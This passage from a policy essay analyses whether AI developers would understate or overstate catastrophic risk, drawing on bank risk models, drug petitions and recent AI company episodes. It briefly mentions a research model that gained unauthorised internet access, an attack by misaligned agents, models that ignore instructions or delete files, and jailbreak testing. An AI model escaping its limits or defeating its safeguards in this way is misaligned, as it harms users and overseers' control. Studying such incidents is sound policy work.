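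Economists also disagree about whether each extra competitor makes matters worse. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) presents an earlier model in which two competitors are more reckless than either one or many. In that model, the danger depends only on the least careful competitor, and when there are many competitors, a slightly more powerful system is less likely to decide who wins. The competitor that values winning most sets the level of risk, and the others match it because holding back alone would hurt their chances without making anyone safer. If real companies behave like this, the incentives of the company keenest to win matter more than those of the average company.

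The firms in these models know the risk and choose how much of it to take, but they don't submit risk estimates. Their choices are still relevant to reporting because a company that will accept more risk has a higher break-even risk. If reporting a high figure meant having to wait, that company would want to understate its honest estimate in more cases.

### What AI companies have done

A company can accept a large risk without hiding it. If no rule requires a delay, it can say that the risk is 10 percent and release the model anyway. Much of the public evidence that competition affects AI companies' safety decisions shows companies accepting risk openly.

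For example, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. From 2024, a footnote in Anthropic's older policy made a similar exception. If a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, on the grounds that this would add little to the total risk. It would then publicly acknowledge the overall danger.

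These clauses allow a company to take more risk but also require it to say so. They leave room for a slanted judgement, because the company itself decides how much risk its model adds, and almost any model can seem to add little risk once a competitor has released something dangerous.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The organisers of a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited the decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The change shows that the company was no longer willing to promise to pause alone, but not that it understates risk. It may even make Anthropic's estimates more candid, because a company that must stop when it finds a high risk has a reason not to find one. Anthropic now has less reason to avoid such a finding,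 though its findings also have less effect on what it does.

Late and missing safety reports are closer to withholding. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the first model card, a short document on the model's testing and limits, some weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying that it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August. Haste explains these cases about as well as concealment does, since a company in a hurry may finish the model before the paperwork. All three cases predate SB 53 and its compulsory summaries, so they may be weak evidence of what companies would do today.

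A dispute at OpenAI concerns what employees can tell outsiders. On October 9, 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

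The three researchers dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported hearing that the problem was the manner of communicating with the evaluator METR, and said talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

An outsider can't tell from these statements who is right. A company has legitimate secrets, and an employee can mishandle them with good intentions. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, some of the staff who run the tests may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. A pooled assessment depends on those staff, so their caution would make a low official risk estimate harder to challenge.

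OpenAI has also reported a high risk when a lower rating would have been more convenient. It gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra its top rating for cyber capability, "Critical", which under the 2025 framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, found that both models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The test had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. The institute said the result supported OpenAI's rating.

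OpenAI's "Critical" rating of GPT-6.2 Astra is good evidence that a leading company will sometimes publish an alarming assessment of its own product, but weaker evidence about what the company would do under a delay rule. The rating didn't keep the model off the market. Customers also learn from the rating how capable the model is, and a lower one would have looked bad once the institute published its results. If "Critical" had meant a six-month halt, OpenAI would have had much more reason to argue that the model fell just short.

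OpenAI lost development time in September 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. It now runs frontier training without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Axios had reported in August that the company was also pausing some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks.

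No one outside OpenAI forced the September pause, as far as the company's account shows, and its competitors didn't have to stop. At Gan's 2.75 percent a month, an eleven-day pause would reduce a lab's expected payoff by about 1 percent, compared with roughly 15 percent for a six-month delay. The pause also followed an actual incident, whereas a pool would ask companies to stop because of one that might happen.

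In these episodes, companies accepted more risk because of their competitors, published some evidence late, and occasionally gave something up to act on a danger. None of the episodes shows a company submitting a lower probability of catastrophe than it believed. An industry where regulators have relied on companies' own estimates for years can help show what happens when those estimates determine what a company must pay.

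### Banks that estimate their own risk

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, or equity, so that shareholders absorb losses first. Equity is expensive for banks, and riskier loans require more of it. Under Basel II, an international agreement that Germany adopted in 2007, large banks could use their own models to estimate the chance that a borrower would default within a year. A lower estimate saved the bank money immediately, while depositors, other banks and taxpayers would share the damage if the bank failed.

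*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses loan records covering 1,603 German banks, of which 45 chose to use their own models to calculate required equity. Regulators approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years these 45 banks estimated default risk for all their corporate borrowers, although the estimates affected required equity only in the approved portfolios. Sometimes two banks had lent to the same firm, but only one bank's estimate counted towards its required equity. In these cases, the paper directly compares the two banks' estimates of that firm's chance of default.

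The banks' default estimates for the same firm in the same year were 22 to 29 percent lower when those estimates affected required equity. The lower estimates reduced required equity for a typical loan by 12.5 to 17.5 percent. Using actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates would have raised required equity across all the approved portfolios by 76 percent, or €34.7 billion.

The banks seem to have known that these loans were risky, because they charged higher interest on them. Estimates were also lower at banks that were short of equity, which had the most to gain. But Behn and colleagues found no significant drop in the estimates when existing loans moved into an approved portfolio. The shortfall was worst for loans that banks made after the reform. They conclude that the new rules changed the banks' incentives, which in turn affected how well the models worked, but they don't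 allege fraud. AI developers could similarly understate risk by choosing tests and assumptions that happen to suit them, without anyone deciding to lie.

A study of American lending comes closer to a pooled assessment, because several competitors were estimating the same risk at the same time. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) uses reports from 2010 to 2013 by 15 very large banks on 14,870 syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly to one borrower. For each loan, it compares a bank's estimate of default risk with the median estimate from the banks that reported on it.

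Banks with less equity reported lower risks. Averaged over a portfolio, the difference between low-equity and high-equity banks was as large as one percentage point, which could improve a bank's main regulatory ratio by as much as a third. The pattern remained when Plosser and Santos allowed for lasting differences between banks, such as some being less cautious than others, so a given bank tended to report lower risks when its own equity was low. The pattern was also stronger for privately held borrowers, about whom outsiders know less.

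Some of the evidence is less consistent. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, compared nine large American banks' risk estimates for shared loans. The estimates differed widely, but only a few banks were consistently high or low. The two main studies also disagree about where understatement is greatest. Behn and colleagues found it among the safest borrowers, and Plosser and Santos among riskier ones, yet both explain their result by the shape of the same regulatory formula. This casts a little doubt on the explanation, but not on the basic finding that banks with more to gain report less risk.

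*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examines a forecast that regulators can check within months. Banks report a daily trading loss that they expect to exceed on only one day in a hundred, or 0.63 times a quarter. The sample contains 497 quarterly observations of large banks in the United States, Europe and Canada between 2002 and 2013. Banks exceeded the reported loss an average of 0.54 times a quarter. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more of these breaches in the next quarter.

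That average was slightly below the expected number, so these banks didn't always understate their risk. Before 2007 they had only 0.09 breaches a quarter, so their forecasts were too pessimistic if anything. During the financial crisis the figure rose to 1.52. Markets had become more volatile, but Begley and colleagues compared banks within the same quarter and still found that losing equity led to more breaches, so the reports were least reliable when errors could do the most damage.

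Regulators did penalise breaches. A bank with five or more in a year faced closer scrutiny and had to hold more equity. Banks just over that threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the following quarter as banks just under it. Begley and colleagues argue that a bank over the threshold had already incurred much of the penalty and had less to lose from further breaches. A pool that punished a developer's first misleading report but hardly punished the next might have the same problem.

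An understatement as large as the German banks' would matter mainly when a developer's honest estimate is just above the pool's trigger. With a trigger of 5 percent, a developer that lowered an honest estimate of 6 percent by 22 to 29 percent would report between 4.3 and 4.7 percent and avoid the delay. If its honest estimate were 8 percent, it would still report more than 5 percent. But there is no particular reason to expect AI developers to understate risk by the same proportion as German banks.

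Banks understated risk even though supervisors had approved their models and the models had to pass an annual check. A regulator can also compare a bank's forecasts with thousands of actual loan defaults. Nobody can check an AI developer's estimate this way for a catastrophe that has never happened, so the developer has more room to understate the risk. It would also bear a smaller share of the harm than a bank bears when its own loan goes bad.

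Other differences suggest that developers would understate risk less than banks do. A developer would submit only one or two estimates, which journalists and its own staff would examine closely, while a bank submits thousands that few people ever see. The developer's staff could also die in the catastrophe they are assessing, a danger bankers don't face when a corporate borrower defaults. And a developer might want to report a high figure if it would hold back a competitor too, whereas a bank gains nothing by overstating the risk of its own loans. The bank studies are therefore most useful for predicting what a developer will report about its own model when only that developer would have to wait.

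Independent estimates may reduce understatement. Behn and colleagues found that banks understated risk less for the few German firms that had a credit rating from an outside agency, perhaps because a supervisor could compare the bank's estimate with the agency's. For AI, an embedded evaluator's estimate of the same model could provide that comparison, provided the evaluator based it on the evidence and not on the developer's conclusions.

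## How could a developer profit by overstating risk?

An AI developer, unlike a bank, may profit by exaggerating a risk. A high pooled figure might halt a competitor's next release, or lead lawmakers to adopt rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. A public report might also impress customers, who may take a dangerous model to be a powerful one.

Companies in other industries have also had opportunities to profit by overstating risk. Some seem to have exaggerated, while others stood to gain from warnings that were true. The fact that a company profited from a warning therefore doesn't show that the warning was false.

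### Freezing a rival

In the earlier model, a developer that thinks there is no danger wants a delay only if G, what it gains when its rivals wait, is larger than C, what it loses by waiting itself. G is larger than C for a follower when only the leader has to wait.

A developer could also profit by overstating risk under a rule that stops everyone, if the delay came at a convenient time. Suppose a company launched a model last week and plans its next one in eight months. A six-month halt on new releases might cost it 1 instead of 12, while a rival with a launch due next month would lose most of the six months. If the rival's delay is worth 9 to the company, the company's break-even risk is minus 8 percent, so it wants the halt even if it thinks every model is safe.

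To profit from overstating risk, a developer also needs its report to affect the decision, and decision-makers must be unable to dismiss a false alarm quickly. American drug makers have benefited from false alarms that took a long time to dismiss.

When the legal protection on a brand-name drug ends, other companies can sell cheaper generic copies, and the brand typically loses 45 to 90 percent of its market share within a year. Before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a generic, anyone can file a "citizen petition" asking it to reject the application or require more tests. Congress and the FDA meant people to use these petitions to raise safety concerns. But according to *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games* (2017), delaying a generic by even a few months can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to the brand.

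*Citizen Petitions* (Carrier and Minniti, 2016) examined all 124 petitions against pending generics from 2011 to 2015. Brand-name companies filed 92 percent of them. The FDA had ruled on the substance 109 times and denied the petition 100 times, or 92 percent. Carrier and Minniti classified partly granted petitions by their practical effect, which makes their denial rate higher than the official one. The FDA's *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications* covers 265 petitions resolved from fiscal 2008 to 2023. The agency denied 71 percent, partly granted 22 percent and fully granted 4 percent, and companies withdrew the rest.

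The timing of the petitions looks more suspicious than the denial rate. Fifty petitions arrived within six months of the date when a patent or other protection on the brand-name drug expired, and the FDA denied 49 of them. Bayer filed a petition the day before a patent on Mirena, a contraceptive device, expired. The average petition also grew from 14 pages in 2011 to 32 in 2015, although longer petitions were less likely to succeed. Carrier and Minniti suspect that companies wrote long petitions to slow the FDA down.

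How often the tactic worked is less clear. Between 2011 and 2015, the FDA approved 6 generics on the day it ruled on a petition against them and another 17 within a month, and it denied the petition every time. Brookings' *The FDA could do more to promote generic competition* (2022) found 15 more same-day cases from 2016 to 2019, in which the FDA took an average of 161 days to rule. The agency may have held up these generics until it had dealt with the petitions. But *Five Actions to Stop Citizen Petition Abuse* points out that the FDA may instead have decided on the petitions earlier and announced its decisions only when the generics were ready, leaving the brands less opportunity to go to court. The FDA reported only ten delayed approvals from 2008 to 2015, but the true number is probably higher because it doesn't count a delay if it answers the petition within the legal deadline of 150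 days.

A petition can be worth filing even if it rarely works. Brookings cites a study in which petitions delayed a generic version of a depression drug by 133 days, during which the brand earned $600 million in sales, or about $4.5 million a day. At that rate, a one-in-ten chance of a 30-day delay protects $13.5 million in expected sales. The brand would have kept some of those sales even with a generic on the market, but filing a petition takes little more than the time of some lawyers and scientists.

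A company whose petition was denied may have sincerely wanted a stricter standard than the FDA thought necessary. Petitioners often asked for more tests without claiming that a generic was dangerous. Allergan, for example, wanted additional studies of generic versions of its eye drug Restasis, and the FDA refused in a 45-page response. When two companies asked the FDA in 2011 to limit certain impurities in oxycodone painkillers, the agency agreed that the limits were in the interest of public health.

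However, concern for patients doesn't easily explain why so many petitions came so late, since a company worried about generic copies could usually have said so earlier. Together, the denials and the timing suggest that many brand-name companies overstated the risk of their rivals' products.

A petition against a generic doesn't take the petitioner's own drug off the market, so the drug cases are most relevant to a pool in which a finding of high risk would stop only a rival. Overstatement may be a worse problem for AI in one respect. The FDA has the generic maker's test data and long experience of judging such data, while a pool would find it much harder to refute a claim that a competitor's unreleased model could help someone engineer a pandemic.

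### Rules that cost rivals more

A competitive advantage from regulation can last much longer than a six-month freeze, but it depends on more conditions. Lawmakers have to act on the pooled figure, and the resulting rules have to burden competitors more than they burden the developer that exaggerated the risk.

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains why a company might welcome a rule that raises its own costs. In a market with one dominant firm and many small ones, the small firms produce less if their costs go up, so the dominant firm can charge more or sell more. It gains if the price it can charge for its original output rises by more than its average cost does. Unlike a company that cuts prices to ruin its competitors, it doesn't have to lose money first. The paper gives the example of a compulsory product standard, which may exclude competitors while costing the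 dominant firm almost nothing.

When the rule doesn't change what customers want, their condition is

a/m < 1 / (1 + d/((1 − s)f))

where a is the increase in the dominant firm's average cost and m is the increase in the small firms' marginal cost, meaning the cost of supplying one more unit. The dominant firm's market share is s. If the price rises by 1 percent, customers buy d percent less and the small firms, at unchanged costs, supply f percent more.

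Suppose the dominant firm has 60 percent of the market, d is 1 and f is 2. The right-hand side is then 0.44, so if a rule adds $1 to the small firms' marginal cost, the dominant firm gains as long as its own average cost rises by less than 44 cents. If d is 3, meaning customers give up the product more readily when its price rises, the limit falls to 21 cents and the rule is worth less to the dominant firm.

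Many safety rules impose fixed costs, which don't depend on how much a company sells. An annual audit that costs $20 million would take 0.1 percent of the revenue of a developer with sales of $20 billion, and half the revenue of one with sales of $40 million. The audit might drive the smaller company out of business or keep a similar one from entering the market, even though it wouldn't raise either company's marginal cost.

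The terms of a rule can matter as much as its cost. If a rule required developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model after release, a company that runs its model on its own servers could comply because it can switch the model off. The developer of an open-weight model couldn't comply, because it can't delete copies that others have downloaded.

Salop and Scheffman also find that a rule can raise profits across an industry even if every firm's costs go up equally. This requires barriers that keep new firms out, customers with few alternatives, and marginal costs that rise by more than average costs. Under those conditions, all the members of a pool could gain from the same exaggeration, and averaging their estimates wouldn't correct it.

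A company that wants regulation to protect it from competitors may not need to exaggerate risk, because others may already be arguing for regulation. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) describes laws that closed American bars on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers gained because the laws shut down their legal competitors. Yandle, an economist who had reviewed proposed federal regulations, was surprised to find that industry representatives sometimes feared losing costly rules. He concluded that industries want protection from competition and technological change, and that a carefully written regulation can provide it while appearing to serve only the public.

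In a pool, the Baptists might be independent researchers who sincerely believe that the risk is high. A developer that stood to gain from strict rules could decline to challenge their estimate. If it endorsed their estimate while privately believing the risk was lower, it would be overstating the risk, but outsiders would have no obvious reason to suspect it.

Yandle also argues that regulators prefer simple, uniform rules, which are easier to enforce and seem fair. A uniform rule with a large fixed cost would suit an established company, even if nobody designed the rule to help it.

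DuPont is a well-known example of a company that stood to gain from regulation of its own product. It made about a quarter of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. DuPont spent the next decade arguing that the evidence didn't justify strict regulation. In September 1986 it announced its support for international limits, which governments agreed on a year later in the Montreal Protocol.

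The commercial account is that DuPont came to support limits on CFCs because it expected to make money from substitutes. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue along these lines in *There's Money in the Air* (1997). CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, while the substitutes would sell for several times the price and were harder for small producers to develop. But customers had little reason to pay more while CFCs remained legal. DuPont also wanted the limits to be international, because American limits alone would have let its European competitors keep selling CFCs.

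According to the scientific account, DuPont responded to better evidence. British researchers reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987 research flights found strong evidence that chlorine from CFCs was responsible. In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman was still telling senators that the science didn't show a need for drastic cuts. Later that month, a panel led by NASA reported that ozone was also declining over the Northern Hemisphere, and within two weeks DuPont promised to stop making CFCs.

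The commercial account explains well why DuPont preferred international limits. The scientific account better explains the decision of March 1988, because the evidence had changed that month while the market for substitutes hardly had. DuPont probably had both motives. Either way, it didn't exaggerate the risk, since CFCs were destroying the ozone layer and the company had been slower than independent scientists to accept it.

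Philip Morris, which sold about half the cigarettes in the United States, likewise supported regulation of a product that was undoubtedly dangerous. Alongside leading public health groups, it backed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009, which gave the FDA authority over cigarettes, restricted advertising and made it harder to introduce new tobacco products. Its main competitors opposed the law, which opponents nicknamed the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" after the company's best-selling brand. Limits on advertising tend to help the brand that smokers already know.

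Philip Morris may have had other reasons for supporting the Act, such as improving its reputation or avoiding a harsher law later. The Act doesn't let the FDA ban cigarettes outright. A decade later the company still had about half the market, so if the law helped, it protected Philip Morris' share rather than enlarging it. The company didn't need to exaggerate the danger, since smoking was killing more than 400,000 Americans a year. In 2006, a federal judge found that Philip Morris and other tobacco companies had deceived the public for decades by understating how harmful smoking was.

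DuPont and Philip Morris both supported regulation only after the evidence of harm was very strong, when exaggeration would have added little. The evidence on catastrophic AI risk is much less settled, so a developer with a similar commercial interest would have more room to exaggerate, and outsiders would find the exaggeration harder to detect.

A company may also support regulation that helps it without harming competitors. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts the system for a field such as medicine. Each would like the other to pay for safety. With suitable minimum standards for both, each can invest more without worrying that the other will do less, and both can have higher profits and a safer product.

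Weak standards aimed mainly at the specialist can make the final product less safe than it would be with no regulation, because the developer spends less on safety when it knows that the law will make the specialist cover the difference. Laufer and colleagues model safety spending, not risk reports, but a developer in this position would have a reason to overstate the danger from how others use its model and understate the danger from the model itself.

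### Danger as advertising

A developer could profit from an alarming report even if it delayed no one and led to no new law. A model that can break into a well-defended network can probably also find the flaws in a customer's software, so a warning about the first ability advertises the second. Investors may draw the same conclusion, as may engineers who want to work on the most capable systems.

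Overstating risk works as publicity only if the audience sees the warning and connects it to something useful. A report that a model could design a dangerous virus suggests skill in biology, which drug companies would pay for, while a report that it ignores instructions or deletes its users' files suggests a product to avoid. A developer that wanted publicity would therefore have more reason to exaggerate what its model can do than how badly it behaves. It would also have reason to say that its safeguards work, because customers want the ability without the danger. It could do both by giving a high figure for the model's abilities and a low one for the chance of catastrophe.

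A delay rule discourages this kind of advertising. Suppose that publicity from a high report is worth 3 to the leader in the earlier model, which would have to wait alone. The risk above which it prefers to send a high report then falls from 12 percent to 9 percent. Below 9 percent, the publicity doesn't make up for what the leader loses by waiting. Without a delay rule, the leader's only reasons not to seek this publicity would be that it might be caught or frighten people.

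A confidential pool would also weaken the motive to overstate risk. If the pool publishes only a combined figure, customers can't tell which company's model raised it. A high average might make the industry look impressive, but each developer would share the attention with its rivals. A developer that wanted publicity would do better to issue its own warning, and it could still send the pool a much lower figure. The developer would struggle to explain the gap to an evaluator who could see both.

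None of the older cases is a good test of this idea. Drug, chemical and tobacco companies did not want to persuade customers that their products were dangerous. Arms manufacturers do advertise how much damage their products can do, but their customers want weapons that do damage. Critics have accused today's AI companies of marketing through fear, and the evidence for that has to come from the companies' own conduct.

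### What exaggeration costs

An AI developer can't separate itself from its competitors as easily as a brand-name drug company, which can question a generic and say that its own drug is the safe original. The leading AI companies train their models in similar ways, so a developer that claims a rival's model could help someone build a biological weapon can expect people to ask whether its own model could too. The developer might answer that its safeguards are better, but then it has to persuade the pool to treat the two models differently.

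If a developer overstates risk, the resulting assessment may stop its own releases. This could happen even to a developer that is behind and expects only the leader to be delayed, if the pool can extend the delay to others after seeing the evidence. Lawmakers might also go further than the developer intended. A company that exaggerates risk in the hope of bringing about annual audits could end up with a licensing system that delays every model it makes.

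A high report could also increase the developer's legal liability. Suppose a company privately believes the risk is 2 percent, reports 10 percent to hold back a rival, and later releases a model that causes serious harm. The victims' lawyers could use the report as evidence that the company knew of a large risk and released the model anyway. To defend itself, the company would have to say that it hadn't believed its own figure. It might then be admitting that it broke California's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which also covers exaggeration.

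European regulators have punished a company for exaggerating the danger of a competitor's product. In October 2024, the European Commission fined the drug maker Teva more than €460 million over its multiple sclerosis drug Copaxone. According to ABC News' *EU Commission fines Teva $500 million*, the Commission found that Teva had misused the patent system and spread doubts about the safety and effectiveness of a rival drug, contradicting the findings of health authorities. The fine covers both offences, so it is unclear how much of it was for the exaggeration. Daily Sabah's *EU slaps Israeli generic drugmaker Teva with 500M antitrust fine* reported that Teva planned to appeal. In the United States, Teva had filed eight petitions against generic competition for Copaxone, and the FDA denied all of them.

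American companies face less legal risk when they make their claims to the government, because the First Amendment protects the right to petition it. Antitrust law generally applies to such petitions only if they are a sham. In 2017, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued the drug maker ViroPharma over 24 petitions and 22 other filings about one antibiotic, alleging that they lacked any supporting clinical data and had cost hundreds of millions of dollars by delaying generics. The courts dismissed the case because the FTC hadn't shown that the company was breaking the law or about to do so, and they didn't decide whether the petitions were a sham. A developer that exaggerated a rival's risk in a report to a government-run pool might claim similar protection.

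Even so, companies filed only 4 petitions in fiscal 2023, down from 37 in 2013, and the FDA reported that year that petitions had delayed no approvals. In guidance drafted in 2018 and finalised in 2019, the agency said it would refer a petition to the FTC if it concluded that the main purpose was delay, and would report such findings to Congress. The FDA thinks the guidance may have contributed to the fall. If it did, a pool might discourage some exaggeration just by asking when a developer first knew about a danger and why it waited to report it.

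A developer that exaggerates risk also makes its later warnings less believable. Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous, and a careful developer reports high risk for 90 percent of the dangerous models and, by mistake, for 10 percent of the safe ones. Half of its high-risk reports are correct. If it starts reporting high risk for 40 percent of the safe models, only one in five of those reports is correct. A regulator that delays a release when it thinks the chance of danger is at least 30 percent would have acted on the careful developer's warnings, but once it noticed the change, it would ignore them, including the correct ones.

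## Are the leading companies' public warnings a competitive strategy?

AI companies have warned about their own products since at least 2019, and critics have called the warnings salesmanship for just as long. A warning is an overstatement only if the company privately thinks the risk is lower, and outsiders can rarely observe what a company thinks. Critics often treat evidence that a warning is good for business as evidence that the company doesn't believe it.

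### Models too dangerous to release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of passable prose, and withheld the full version because people might use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. Some researchers dismissed the warning as a publicity stunt. OpenAI released larger and larger versions over the next nine months, and when it published the full model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

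OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 now looks excessive, because the model was weak by later standards. But OpenAI had described the staged release as an experiment in how to handle more dangerous models later, and it had no product to sell at the time. It did need money, and it set up a for-profit arm in March 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft in July. The episode is consistent with sincere caution, publicity for investors, or both.

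More can be checked in the case of Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on April 7, announced that the company would not release the model to the public. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations would use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Anthropic warned that once such abilities spread, the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

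Sam Altman ridiculed the announcement later that month. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that he told the podcaster Ashlee Vance it was "clearly incredible marketing", and compared Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb and then offers to sell you a shelter for $100 million. The figure seems to be a jab at Anthropic's promise to give participants up to $100 million of free use of the model. However, free credits are a common way to win customers, and Anthropic planned to charge high prices once they ran out.

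As a competitor, Altman also had reasons to belittle the warning, and he told Vance that OpenAI would lean toward broader releases. But Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that by June, OpenAI was giving only vetted researchers and partners unrestricted access to its models with strong hacking skills.

Unlike most warnings about AI, the claims about Mythos Preview could be partly checked, because software maintainers can tell whether a reported flaw is real. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it, and the maintainers fixed it. By June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the project's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. On the day Anthropic announced that it would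 restrict the model to security researchers, Willison (2026), an independent software developer, supported the decision in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

So Anthropic didn't make up the ability. The flaws are weaker evidence for its claim about severe consequences, because those depend on how quickly defenders repair their systems and who else gets a similar model.

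On June 9, nine weeks after the warning, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Fortune (2026) noted that the release came just over a week after the company had confidentially filed to go public. The short gap between the warning and the release invites the suspicion that the danger was never that great.

Anthropic's April announcement answers part of that suspicion. In it, the company said it wanted to offer models of this class widely once it had better safeguards, and would first try them on a less dangerous model. Fable 5 has those safeguards. Separate AI systems detect requests about hacking, and most requests about biology and chemistry, and pass them to a weaker model. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, went only to vetted users. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, mentions observers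 who suspect Anthropic of trying to persuade the market that it has the most powerful technology, but calls the split between two versions reasonable.

The release may still have been hasty. Anthropic wrote that its priority was to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, even if the safeguards blocked harmless requests. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards on almost any request. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. If commercial pressure distorted Anthropic's judgement, it could have made the April warning too strong or the June reassurance too confident, and we can't tell which from the nine-week gap.

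### The calls to slow down

In September 2026 the warnings shifted from particular models to the whole industry. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Two days after that, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives".

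Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* appeared soon afterwards. Besides the botnet warning and the offer to admit embedded evaluators, it contains a plan for slowing the whole field. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Democratic governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei says pacing doesn't mean halting model training.

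Amodei explains the change of position by saying that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and that the attack by OpenAI's agents had shown what a badly aligned swarm might do. He thinks proposals for a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about aligning dangerous models from the weak ones available then.

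OpenAI broadly agreed. Its representatives told reporters that the company had talked with Anthropic, Google and others about pausing development. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic called for regulation and independent testing before release. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both, said people should believe the warnings.

Amodei writes in his essay that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A suspicious reader might take this as an admission of self-interest, since a leading company has obvious reasons to like a slowdown that preserves everyone's position. But a sincere proposal would probably include the same assurance, because any workable agreement would need terms that companies could accept without ruining themselves.

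### The accusers' case

*Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, examines what the companies stood to gain from their warnings. The experts, analysts and former government evaluators it cites pointed mainly to money and power. Both companies were preparing to go public, and presenting themselves as cautious market leaders might attract investors. They could also influence the rules for their industry ahead of the midterm elections. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed to its recent pause in training.

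The financial motive was large. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share sale on November 19 raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a record. At that valuation, a warning that led investors to value the company 1 percent more highly would gain its shareholders $15 billion. Nobody has shown that the warnings had such an effect, and they might as easily have lowered the price by making strict regulation more likely.

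*AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) makes the most careful version of the marketing argument. Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, accepts that the risks can be real but argues that the warnings help to sell AI anyway, "intentional or not", because customers may reason that a technology capable of ending civilisation can surely handle their email.

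That may be true, but if sincere and cynical warnings sell equally well, we can't tell whether a warning is sincere from the fact that it sells. Serazio also recalls that prominent researchers and executives issued similar warnings in an open letter in March 2023, before most of the money arrived. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, and their themes included entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Companies advertising to ordinary customers seem to prefer to talk about usefulness, so if fear sells AI, it probably sells it to investors and large businesses.

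David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, dismisses calls for a slowdown as fearmongering by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". In October 2025, he accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators and so get rules that suit it and burden smaller firms.

One way to test this is to compare what companies say with what they lobby for. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out in September that OpenAI had tried in several states, including Massachusetts, to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits. Yet its representatives were telling reporters that the labs needed independent auditors. This contradiction is a good reason to distrust OpenAI's public support for auditing, but it fits poorly with Sacks' theory. Compulsory audits would burden small companies most, so a company that wanted regulation to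 keep out competitors would have some reason to support them. OpenAI behaved more like a company that wanted to avoid the expense, or that hoped for a milder national law.

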